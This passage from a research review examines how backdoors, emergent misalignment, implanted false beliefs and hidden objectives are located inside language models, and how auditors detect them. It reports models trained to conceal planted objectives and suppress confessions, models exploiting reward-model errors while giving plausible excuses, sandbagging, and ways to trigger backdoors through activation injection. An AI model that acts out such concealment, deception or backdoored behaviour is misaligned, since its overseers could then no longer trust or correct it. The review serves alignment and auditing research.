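| Llama, refusal | 100% | 98% | 70% |
| Llama, harmful compliance | 76% | 8% | 4% |
| Qwen, news label | 92% | 60% | 31% |
| Qwen, refusal | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| Qwen, harmful compliance | 79% | 67% | 54% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that removing about 3% of the heads can cut a backdoor's success by over 90%, which is true of only two of the six cases. In Qwen, the refusal backdoor worked slightly better with 32 heads removed than with 16. Other heads may be compensating, or the backdoor may depend mostly on MLP blocks, which this ranking leaves out.

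Removing a single head made little difference in most of these cases. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports much larger effects, with backdoor success falling by 38.2% to 60.2% when individual heads in critical layers could no longer attend selectively to tokens. So there may be no typical number of heads that a trained-in backdoor needs.

The news backdoor resembles one that Li and colleagues edited into the MLP matrices of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The attention heads that Yu and colleagues found may be passing on something that retrained MLP blocks wrote to the residual stream, and the effect of Li and colleagues' edit also has to pass through attention to reach the end of the prompt. The two results therefore don't show that training puts this backdoor in attention heads while editing puts it in MLP blocks. A fair comparison would install the same backdoor in the same model by both methods and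 then swap weights between the versions.

Yu and colleagues found that the heads' outputs can control the backdoor. They added up the average outputs of the top 32 heads and inserted the sum into the residual stream at one layer. At the best layer, Llama then complied with 85% of harmful requests without the trigger, compared with 7% when the sum came from random heads. For Qwen the figure was only 27%. An outsider can therefore switch on at least some trained-in backdoors by intervening at a single layer, but training may not have changed any weights at that layer.

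### Backdoors from pretraining

All of these backdoors came from fine-tuning a finished model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors learned during pretraining, which is closer to how a model acquires most of its dispositions. The Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion weights, switch from English to French or German after a particular sequence of three Latin words. Their developers planted this harmless behaviour for research.

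Lasnier and colleagues transplanted activations from prompts with the real trigger into prompts with a fake one and found that the models detect the trigger early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through their layers. They then listed the ten attention heads that contributed most to the language switch and the ten that contributed most to continuing a text already in French or German. The two lists usually shared three to six heads, far more than chance would produce. Lasnier and colleagues infer that the backdoor adds only a way to activate the mechanism the model already uses to choose a language.

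This is plausible, but the word "existing" goes a little beyond the evidence, because the models learned the languages and the backdoors in the same pretraining. Showing which came first would require checkpoints from pretraining. The overlap also doesn't show that the shared heads are essential. Removing them clearly hurt the models' predictions of German text but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French had become a default for these models because so much of their training data was in French.

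If training commonly adds a small trigger to mechanisms that serve other purposes, a backdoor may have no single location. The parts that recognize the trigger, link it to the response and produce the response could all be in different places, and only some of them would be new. Lasnier and colleagues say it is an open question whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

### Emergent misalignment

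Emergent misalignment is much broader than a backdoor, which is narrow by design. A model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. In the original experiments, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary programming requests answered with insecure code. Some of the models' answers to unrelated questions then expressed misogyny or a wish to destroy humanity. Later researchers got the same effect by training models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports.

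The broad misbehaviour in the first experiments was an unplanned result of deliberate training. It is the broadest disposition researchers have tried to locate in this way, but calling it a value would be premature. In the usual test, the model answers eight open-ended questions, and another language model judges whether the answers are coherent and misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate for the same answers changes substantially with the judge or threshold used, and that the measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

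In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues found that a single rank-one adapter at one layer is enough to cause emergent misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced this in Qwen2.5-14B by training on risky financial advice, and also got the effect with rank-32 adapters throughout the network.

Turner and colleagues showed that a rank-one adapter can sometimes produce a broad disposition. This was surprising because the adapter makes the same kind of change to a matrix as a ROME edit, which seemed poorly suited to that. The most likely reason it works is that the model could already produce this kind of misbehaviour, and the adapter only had to make it more likely.

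The result is much weaker evidence about where training puts emergent misalignment, because training could make changes in only one place. In the two-weight model, training with b frozen ends at a = 4 and b = 1, exactly like the edit. When training confined to one site produces the behaviour, it shows that the site can hold the behaviour, as a successful edit does, but not that training would use that site if it were free to change others. The same is true of Chang and colleagues' injection tests, which also confined training to chosen weights.

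### When training can change everything

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) compared restricted and unrestricted training by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on the same 6,000 examples of insecure code, either with LoRA adapters of different ranks or by changing all the weights.

The model gave misaligned answers to the eight questions 10.4% of the time with rank-1 adapters, 7.4% with rank 8, 5.1% with rank 32 and 1.3% with rank 64. With full fine-tuning, the rate was about 0.3%. The model still learned to write insecure code, but its bad behaviour hardly spread to other topics.

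They also defined a misalignment direction as the difference between the model's average activations for misaligned and aligned answers. Low-rank training moved the activations in this direction, with a cosine of 0.17 at rank 1. (A cosine of 1 would mean the same direction, and 0 would mean no relation.) Full fine-tuning moved them slightly away from it, with a cosine of −0.10.

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little room to learn the flaws in the code separately, so training uses a general tendency to misbehave that the model already has. Full fine-tuning has enough room for a narrower solution. The weights that training is allowed to change can affect where the new behaviour goes and also how far it spreads, which the two-weight model couldn't show.

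The explanation doesn't cover every case. On the same data, models with 7 and 14 billion weights showed little misalignment at any rank. When the training data was harmful medical advice instead of insecure code, full fine-tuning of the 32-billion-weight model produced misaligned answers about 22% of the time. So full fine-tuning doesn't reliably prevent emergent misalignment, and the contrast between the methods may be specific to this model family and to insecure code.

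The medical model gives a better idea of what unrestricted training does when the misbehaviour spreads. Drake and Eberstadt took the total change that fine-tuning had made to the weights and kept only its largest components. A single component would be a rank-one change. As they kept more components, up to 256, the rate of misaligned answers rose steadily towards that of the fully trained model. So although a rank-one change can cause emergent misalignment, full fine-tuning produced it here with a change that was spread over many directions. (This describes the change within the weight matrices, and doesn't tell us which layers matter most.)

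Removing the medical model's own misalignment direction from its activations reduced misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing random directions made no difference. The direction therefore contributes to the misaligned answers, but about half of them remain without it.

Trying to keep training away from the misalignment direction can also backfire. When Drake and Eberstadt pushed a 7-billion-weight model's activations away from that direction throughout fine-tuning on the medical advice, the rate of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. They think training counteracted the push by moving the weights even further in the misaligned direction. Pushing in random directions didn't have this effect. Training often fits its data even when someone interferes at one site, so a disposition that normally forms at that site might then form elsewhere.

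### Do different training runs use the same place?

If several training runs put emergent misalignment in the same place, auditors could look there in a new model. There is some evidence that the location is shared. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo et al., 2025) reports similar misalignment directions in models with different fine-tuning, and shows that a direction from one model can suppress misbehaviour in another.

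Drake and Eberstadt found much less overlap. They extracted directions from models trained on code, medical advice, financial advice and sports. A transformer's activations vary far more in some directions than in others, which can make unrelated directions look alike, so they corrected for this. The correction lowered the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. The highest corrected value between two topics was 0.27, for code and medical advice, and the rest were between 0.03 and 0.12. Directions from repeated training runs on the same code data were much closer, with cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. Removing the code direction from the medical model didn't reduce its misbehaviour.

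How similar two directions are doesn't prove whether the same components produce them. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the components in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, which they trained on medical, financial and sports advice with rank-32 adapters throughout the network. For each version, they copied the output of one attention head at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved that model's activations towards the misalignment direction at layer 23.

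They ranked 368 heads this way, and three of the top five were the same in all three versions. Three random sets of five heads would share even one head less than once in a thousand tries. They then replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with those of the original model and, for comparison, did the same with ten sets of random heads from the same layers.

| | Medical | Financial | Sports |
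|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, no replacement | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed coherent, so the reduction didn't come from general damage to the model. Haseeb and Tahir also transplanted the outputs of the three shared heads between versions. On average, this restored between 59% and 119% of the heads' original effect on which of two prepared answers the model preferred. The shared heads seem to work similarly in each version.

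This is good evidence that the three models use some of the same heads. It is less clear that training put the misbehaviour in those heads, because a head's output may differ from the original model's when earlier layers send it different inputs, even if its own weights have barely changed. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their method can't isolate the weight changes responsible. A better test would be to restore the original weights in these heads and leave the rest of the trained model unchanged.

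The main comparison was also small, with nine prompts and sixteen answers to each. All three versions came from the same model and were trained with nearly the same settings. As in the two-weight model, their shared starting point may explain why they ended up in the same place. An auditor couldn't assume that the same heads would matter in another model, or even in this one after a different kind of training.

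Other evidence also suggests that the starting model matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Drake and Eberstadt used a misalignment direction to distinguish aligned from misaligned answers fairly well even in the base model. If the direction was already there, fine-tuning may have changed how often the model uses it without creating it. In that case, an auditor who found the direction in the finished model still wouldn't know which weights the fine-tuning had changed.

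Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders to compare layers. These break activations down into many separate features that people can try to interpret. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that fine-tuning four models changed the activity of only 7% to 27% of these features. Features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to get round a model's restrictions became more active, most clearly in the middle layers. Fine-tuning on harmless examples also changed some features, so the percentages don't measure how much of the network holds the misalignment.

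### How robust is the effect?

Looking for where a disposition is located makes sense only if the disposition is stable. Rao and colleagues doubt that emergent misalignment is as stable as earlier results suggested. They trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and tested it along the way.

When the safe answers in the training data were considerably longer than the risky ones, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to undo the misalignment, and further risky advice didn't bring it back. After Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, much of the apparently rapid recovery went away, and a realigned model could become misaligned again.

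Rao and colleagues also looked for a sudden turn in the adapter's weights, which Turner and colleagues had linked to the start of misalignment. They saw a spike around step 200 in the first round of training, but it didn't coincide with the change in behaviour or return in later rounds. The model gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but they saw no strong sign of misalignment on a standard test of harmful requests.

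Rao and colleagues reproduced the effect. Their experiments mostly concern one model and one kind of advice. But if something as superficial as answer length can determine whether the behaviour returns, a localisation study could easily find the place that responds to length or style instead of the place that produces misbehaviour. Haseeb and Tahir note a similar risk in their own method, because aligned and misaligned answers may also differ in content and style.

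### Dispositions from ordinary training

There is much less evidence about dispositions that models acquire when nobody is trying to plant them. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) compared the base version of Llama-3.2-1B with the version its developer had trained to follow instructions. Chaudhury used 80 pairs of replies from a dataset in which people had marked the more helpful or less harmful reply, copied activations from the trained model into the base model one layer at a time, and measured how much this increased the base model's preference for the marked reply. The middle layers had the largest effect, and a regression singled out layer 8 of 16.

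Chaudhury's experiment doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that this kind of training puts its effects in a narrow band of middle layers. The activations at layer 8 are a running total, so copying them also copies the effects of any changes that training made to earlier layers. The regression is puzzling too, because its coefficient for layer 8 is negative, which means that a larger difference between the two models at that layer went with a smaller improvement. Chaudhury also describes the trained model inconsistently, referring both to supervised fine-tuning and to training on human preferences. At best, the results are a reason to look at the middle layers of other models.

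Sycophancy has received more careful study. The sycophancy direction appeared early in OLMo-3's pretraining, which fits the account of emergent misalignment in which fine-tuning uses something already present. But sycophancy is a habit, and we can infer little from its location about where a model would hold honesty or loyalty.

None of these experiments located a value. Chaudhury's test came closest in subject, since helpfulness and harmlessness could both be values, but it only measured which of two prewritten replies a model assigned a higher probability. To locate a value, researchers would need scenarios in which the value would lead to quite different actions, and versions of a model from before and after it acquired the value. They could then swap weights between the versions and see whether the model's choices changed in all the scenarios or only some. Liu and colleagues' method of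 training models on one value at a time could supply both the scenarios and the pairs of models.

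## Do edited-in dispositions behave like trained ones?

Edited-in and trained-in dispositions may produce similar behaviour even if they depend on different weights. If so, a model with an edited-in disposition could reasonably stand in for one that acquired it in training, at least in studies of behaviour. Most of the evidence on this question is about facts rather than dispositions.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) make the fullest comparison in *Believe It or Not*. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and measured "belief depth", or how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining. A deep belief is general (the model uses it in related tasks), robust (the model maintains it when challenged) and represented inside the model much as true statements are.

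### Three ways to implant a false fact

The 24 facts differ in how hard they should be to accept, given what the model already knows.

| Grade | Number of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
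| After the cutoff | 5 | Assad's government crushed the uprising of December 2024 |

For each fact, Slocum and colleagues wrote a story of several paragraphs about a world in which that fact is true, with background and consequences. The story covers questions that a single sentence leaves open, such as whether a year would still last as long if gravity followed an inverse cube law. The researchers then implanted each story in three ways.

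- For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) and kept the one that worked best. This changes no weights, so it measures how far instructions alone can go.
- For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit. They split the story into single-sentence claims and rewrote each one as a subject whose old object gives way to a new one. In one example, the best temperature for baking a cake changes from 350°F to 450°F.
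- For synthetic document finetuning, they trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on 40,000 generated articles, papers and textbook passages that treat the story as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

### Does the model use the fact?

Three tests measure generality: downstream tasks, questions about causal implications, and Fermi estimates. For the cake fact, a downstream task might be to write code for a smart oven. A question about causal implications might ask what temperature-related safety rules a commercial bakery needs, without mentioning the fact. A Fermi estimate is a rough calculation of a quantity the fact would affect, such as how much bakeries spend maintaining their equipment. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one.

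Prompted and document-trained models mostly used the false facts in all three tests, though less so when the fact was egregious. The effects could extend to distantly related questions. For instance, a model trained to accept the inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The document-trained models also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English. AlphaEdit did badly on all three tests and often implanted one aspect of a story without the rest.

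This is probably because an edit depends on its key. A question about bakery maintenance might not mention the edited subject, so the edit may have almost no effect. To answer as if cakes bake at 450°F, the model would have to recall the edited association without being prompted while working out its answer.

The Fermi test measures belief less directly than it appears to. One of the subtle false facts is that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios. When Slocum and colleagues asked for the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology with finance, the prompted model estimated $23 million and mentioned the Fibonacci discovery as a reason for the field's growth. The edited model estimated $23.4 million and didn't mention it. The judge looked for specific claims from the false story, so the difference in score would come from the mention, not the number.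 Document training makes a model bring up its new fact more often, which may raise its scores on tests like this one. Slocum and colleagues reduced that tendency by using the ordinary web pages and by starting each document with a fixed marker that the model wasn't trained to produce.

### Does the fact survive a challenge?

Slocum and colleagues challenged the models in three ways. They told a model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. They showed it a text containing the false fact and asked what was wrong with the text. They had a second model argue against the false fact over four turns of conversation.

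In the Kansas example, the document-trained model still answered under the warning that the amendment had passed 52% to 48%, though voters had rejected it. The prompted and edited models both gave the true result. In the debates, document-trained models tended to defend the false fact with details from the story, while prompted models often conceded.

More reasoning didn't help much either. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers, to accept six of the false facts. They encouraged it to reason for up to about 1,200 tokens and to look for contradictions, but it changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The researchers suggest that developers may not yet train models to question what they take to be true, so this could change in later models.

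A fact implanted by document training can also be tied to certain situations, though less narrowly than an edited-in one. The model with the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Document-trained models were also much less likely to give the false answer when a search tool returned the true story. But the original model was about as easily swayed by a search result containing the false story, so this seems to be how the model treats search results in general, not a special weakness of implanted facts.

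How well document training worked depended heavily on how plausible the false fact was beforehand. On most measures, the probability that the original model gave to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation. The location of a trained-in behaviour also depends on the model that training starts from.

### Does the model represent the fact as true?

To test how the edited model represented the implanted facts internally, Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe on its layer 35 activations for 200 true and false statements about unrelated things, such as whether a certain airline is a company or a plant. They then applied the probe to statements about the implanted facts. An implanted fact passed if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false.

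Most facts implanted by documents passed this test, apart from the egregious ones. Most facts implanted by prompting also passed, even though prompted models often abandoned them under pressure. Passing is therefore poor evidence that a model will keep to a fact. AlphaEdit did badly on this test as well.

Slocum and colleagues used a stricter test to check whether any direction in the activations separates implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 other true facts in the test without implanting them. They trained an "adversarial probe" to separate true statements from false ones on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. Without the implanted true facts, the probe could succeed by detecting that a statement came from synthetic documents rather than that it was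 false.

The adversarial probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods. The exceptions were eight document-trained facts that were plausible to begin with: all five about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. No linear probe of this kind could distinguish those eight from real knowledge. The probe might be using some quirk of the documents, so detection doesn't prove that the model represents a fact as false. The probe's direction was partly related to how normal or surprising a statement is, and the synthetic documents contained many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text.

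### Was the comparison fair to editing?

AlphaEdit had a harder task than usual in these experiments. In CounterFact, where AlphaEdit did well, the subject is usually a name and the new object is short. A clause from a story is often much more complicated. If the sentence given to the editor is "The amendment passed by 52% to 48%", it doesn't identify the amendment. If the sentence includes the state, the year and the topic, the vectors that AlphaEdit extracts for the subject and object also contain that context, and the edit links the wrong things. Slocum and colleagues describe this trade-off as their most serious problem with editing.

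They tried to improve the edits by testing many phrasings and by giving AlphaEdit several rewrites of each claim instead of one, but more rewrites didn't consistently improve the results. Their choice of layer may still have hurt the results. They picked it by causal tracing, which Datta and colleagues found works less well than using one good layer for every fact. In their appendix, they also describe the edit as changing the MLP's up-projection, although this family of methods normally changes the down-projection, but that may only be an error in the description.

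Two of their other experiments help explain why document training worked. In one, they replaced the rank-64 adapter with a rank-one adapter, which did much worse after one pass through the documents but implanted the facts strongly after ten. So an edit's low rank isn't what makes it shallow, although the adapters presumably covered many matrices, while AlphaEdit changed one layer.

In the other experiment, they kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, the documents were all paraphrases of the same story. These worked about as well as diverse documents on direct questions but much worse on the tests of generality. So training can also produce a shallow fact if the data repeats the same thing in different words.

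The edited models got a list of short claims, while the document-trained models got thousands of texts that used the fact in different contexts, so it is hard to say how much of AlphaEdit's failure comes from editing as such. Researchers could train only the matrix that AlphaEdit edits, using the full set of documents, and run the same tests. If this implanted the facts deeply, the problem would be how AlphaEdit changes the matrix, not the restriction to one place. *Believe It or Not* gives good evidence that current editing methods implant complex facts shallowly, but weaker evidence that any edit at a single site must do so.

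All of this concerns facts. Slocum and colleagues point out that they studied isolated factual beliefs, not normative ones (beliefs about what is good or what one ought to do). We can't tell from their results whether document training can implant a value deeply, or whether an edit would do worse.

### Does it survive further training?

The challenges above used prompts and conversations. A disposition that withstands argument might still disappear when someone trains the model further, which developers and users of open models often do.

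Li and colleagues claim that backdoors edited into a model with BadEdit keep working after later fine-tuning, with success rates still near 100%. They considered an attacker who uploads an edited model for others to download and adapt. They chose triggers that rarely occur in normal text, partly so that training on clean data wouldn't remove the backdoor. The model doesn't give the bad response to examples without the trigger, so training on those examples doesn't directly correct it.

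The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) presents this durability as an advantage of changing weights directly, on the grounds that later training easily overwrites backdoors planted through poisoned data. But its evidence on BadEdit comes from Li and colleagues' own experiments and so isn't independent.

Trained-in backdoors can last as well. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws when a trigger was present. These backdoors remained active after reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, according to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026). Attackers can also design a trained-in backdoor to last. The P-Trojan method selects trigger tokens for which the backdoor and the normal task require similar changes to the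 model, so later training on the normal task is less likely to undo the backdoor. Durability therefore depends on the trigger and the training data, not only on whether the backdoor came from an edit.

Edited-in facts seem to be less durable than facts a model has already learned. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) compared the two across four kinds of later fine-tuning and found that edited facts were lost more often, while the already learned facts stayed fairly stable. ROME's edits lasted better than MEMIT's, which were made ten at a time. The study is one of the few direct comparisons between edited-in and acquired dispositions. However, the already learned facts may have appeared in thousands of training texts, and a fact learned in a single fine-tuning run might be just as fragile as an edited one.

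Later fine-tuning weakens some edits much more than others. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) made large sets of edits to three models and then fine-tuned them on unrelated commonsense questions. The worst case was AlphaEdit on Llama 2, where the success rate of 1,000 edits fell from 93.2% to 50.5% after training with a LoRA adapter. The success rate of 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL rose by 3.4 percentage points after full fine-tuning. AlphaEdit's edits generally faded more than MEMIT's.

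*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* suggests that AlphaEdit is vulnerable because it writes into directions that ordinary text hardly uses, where later training can add new information freely. That can't be the full explanation. When plain gradient descent changes a matrix W, each step adds terms of the form

−η g kᵀ

where k is a key from the new training data, g is the gradient of the error with respect to W's output, and η is the step size. If a direction x is at right angles to all of those keys, kᵀx is 0 and Wx doesn't change. Training on text that never uses AlphaEdit's directions would leave that part of the matrix exactly as it was.

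The damage must therefore have another cause. The new training data may use directions that were rare in the Wikipedia text AlphaEdit sampled. Changes to earlier layers may alter the key so that it no longer matches the edit, and changes to later layers may alter how the model uses the edited output. A LoRA adapter could also disturb unused directions in the edited matrix, because the adapter's matrix A normally starts with random entries. That would fit the large loss under LoRA only if the adapter covered the edited matrix.

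The experiments differ in too many ways to show that edited-in backdoors last and edited-in facts don't. Li and colleagues planted a few backdoors with rare triggers, while the largest losses came from models with 1,000 edited facts. For a useful comparison, researchers would install the same disposition by editing and by training, make sure that both versions work equally well at first, and then give both models the same further training.

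### Two ways to train in the same falsehood

Training can produce different kinds of disposition even when the model learns to make the same claim. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) show this in *Knowingly Wrong* with false claims, such as that Britain voted to remain in the European Union in 2016. They prepared two sets of false training answers for each of 12 facts for which Qwen3.6-27B clearly favoured the true version before training.

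For the instructed-false set, they told a model to answer questions on the topic incorrectly, always based on the false claim, and never to admit that the claim was false. For the immersive-false set, they described a world in which the claim is true and told the model that it knew this. They then removed these instructions and fine-tuned Qwen on the questions and answers alone, using LoRA adapters. Both kinds of training made Qwen assert the false claim.

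The next experiment tested for emergent misalignment. On one standard set of questions, the instructed-false models gave more misaligned answers than the other version for all 12 facts. On another set, they did so for 11 facts and tied on the twelfth. The training answers did not look harmful. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.25% of any set, compared with about 76% of a set of bad medical advice.

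A truth probe pointed to a possible reason. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured how strongly each trained model still represented the original fact as true:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / spread of scores on unrelated prompts

A large positive score means the true version still ranks well above the false one inside the model, and a negative score means the false version ranks higher. Among the instructed-false models, surviving belief was closely correlated with the rate of misaligned answers (r = 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on the other). Most immersive-false models had negative scores. The models that gave misaligned answers most often were therefore the ones that output the false fact while still representing the true one.

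Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think this inconsistency causes the misalignment. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the correlation comes from only 12 facts, and one of them, about Pluto, didn't fit the pattern. Immersive-false models also misbehaved less than instructed-false ones with the same surviving belief, so something else about the training answers must matter. The instructed answers came from a model following instructions to deceive, and they may reflect that. They scored higher on a direction for sycophancy for all seven facts the researchers examined.

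*Believe It or Not* reports that documents clearly labeled as false still implanted the more plausible facts. But when the training conversations included an instruction to pretend that the fact was true, the model stopped giving the false answer once the instruction was removed. What a model learns from a false statement seems to depend on the statement's role in the training data, not just on how often it appears.

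Neither group tested whether edits cause emergent misalignment, but there is some reason to check. After making edits guided by causal tracing, Guo and colleagues could still read athletes' true sports from the early layers of models that now gave false ones. This resembles the state of the instructed-false models. Edits may not have the same effect, though, because they involve no training on false answers, and that training may be what spreads the misbehaviour.

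### When can an edit stand in for training?

An edit is a reasonable substitute for training when the disposition is a fixed response to a fixed cue and the researcher is studying that response. BadEdit's rule for mislabelling film reviews worked about as reliably as the same rule installed by fine-tuning. A researcher testing whether a filter stops the wrong label from reaching users could use either model.

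An edited-in fact is an adequate substitute for a trained one only if the tests stay close to the wording of the edit. If an edited model answers a question about Kansas correctly after a warning, we still know little about how a document-trained model will respond. Reversing an edit with further training also doesn't show that the same training would remove a fact the model learned in pretraining.

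Habits are harder to judge because some edits have broad effects, as Grimes and colleagues' edit to refusals did. An edited-in habit may behave much like a trained-in one when both only strengthen an existing tendency. Researchers could test this by training one model to flatter, editing another to do so, and comparing them in long conversations, under direct challenge and after further training.

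There is no edited-in value yet to compare with trained ones. The tests of generality matter most for values, and edited-in facts did badly on all three. Even a trained-in value would need checking against more than one kind of training, because a model that has learned to recite a value while representing it as false could behave quite differently from one that has learned to act on it.

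## How well do auditors find objectives that were planted on purpose?

An alignment audit is a search for aims or behaviours that a model's developers didn't intend or that the model doesn't disclose. The auditor may question the model, read its activations or compare its weights with those of an earlier version. An audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because the model may have nothing to find or the methods may have failed. Researchers therefore test auditors on models with a known, planted objective and count how often the auditors find it.

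In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a test as a game between teams of people. Their model's objective was to get high scores from a flawed reward model, even where those scores don't match what people want, and they had trained it to conceal this. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective without knowing in advance what to look for. They also credit this work with the idea of training on documents that describe a behaviour.

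The prompt used to write the documents includes a sample story that shows how they might describe this objective. In the story, researchers discover that reward models throughout the industry favour responses that users dislike, and chatbots learn to exploit these errors. When someone asks a chatbot why it behaves this way, it gives a plausible excuse that doesn't mention its training.

Three successes out of four is encouraging, but if every team had the same chance of success, that chance could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. Teams that already know the answer can't repeat the game. The result may also depend on the objective and on what the auditors can use. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues found that black-box access, which lets auditors see only a model's text, wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

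### Replacing the teams with an agent

For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an agent, a language model that uses tools over many steps. The agent can start each audit with no memory of the last one, so the researchers could repeat the test thousands of times.

After planting the behaviours, they found that many models readily admitted them when asked. To prevent this, they had one model write prompts designed to extract a confession and another rewrite the confessing replies without the admission. They then trained the target models in one of two ways:

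- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used only the cleaned replies, together with conversations that showed the planted behaviour.
- Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also used the original confessions, as examples of what not to write. It reduced confessions further.

Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession produced 56 models. The auditing agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model counted the audit as a success if any of the guesses was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

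Allowing ten guesses makes the test fairly lenient. The agent also has to guess even if it has found nothing, so the scores don't measure how often it would report a planted objective in a model that has none.

A model with a planted objective can also have odd behaviours that nobody intended. An error in the KTO data taught some of the first models to invent the user's next message at the end of their own replies. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. If they had missed the error, an agent that reported this accidental behaviour would have received no credit.

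The behaviours differ in breadth. Giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, for example, works much like a backdoor. Concern for animal welfare and secret loyalty to Russia are the closest to values, but the tests used scenarios written to elicit each behaviour, so the results can't show that the models have values in the broad sense.

### Which tools helped?

The agent could always chat with the model and give it instructions. This table shows its overall success with some of the additional tools.

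| Additional tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

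Text completion makes the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format. User sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling lets the auditor write the opening words of the model's reply. In the versions with generated prompts, another model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at once, and the agent received all the results.

The 58.0% for text completion is an average across models with very different results. On models trained on documents, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of audits after SFT and 82.6% after KTO, which implies an average of only about 31% on models trained on transcripts. This is probably because document training teaches a model to continue texts about its own supposed behaviour, so raw text completion can reproduce those texts. An auditor can therefore do very well by recovering the content of the training data, without learning anything about where the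 model stores the behaviour.

Models trained on transcripts and then with KTO were the hardest to audit. Averaged over all sets of tools, the agent succeeded in 22.2% of these audits, compared with 51.3% for models trained on documents and then with SFT. For the hardest models, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve made the results worse.

White-box tools helped with only some kinds of model. Sheshadri and colleagues tested two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens (which converts a middle layer's activations into predicted words) and activation oracles (models trained to describe another model's activations). For models trained on documents and then with SFT, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference for models trained on transcripts and then with SFT. On models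 that had gone through KTO, the agent did three to four points worse with white-box tools than with chat alone.

All these white-box tools worked on activations at layer 40 or 50 of Llama's 80 layers, so the results don't show how well an auditor might do by examining the weights or activations at other layers.

The tools that read activations also used a fixed set of 50 general prompts. This may explain why they didn't help find the favouritism toward Anthropic's researchers, since a model's activations may show no sign of it until the model gets a message from one of them. User sampling with generated prompts was much more useful, because the model wrote messages from people who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed up on these messages and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of the document-trained model with SFT, and in 14 of 16 audits of the transcript-trained one.

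White-box tools did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific laws came up. The agent found this scepticism in only 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, but in 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles. Text completion and prefilling with generated prompts each led to 15 successes, so the agent didn't need access to the model's internals here.

The results call for some caution, partly because they include 12 of the 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to adjust their tools. All the audited models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B.

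### Why can a good tool fail to help?

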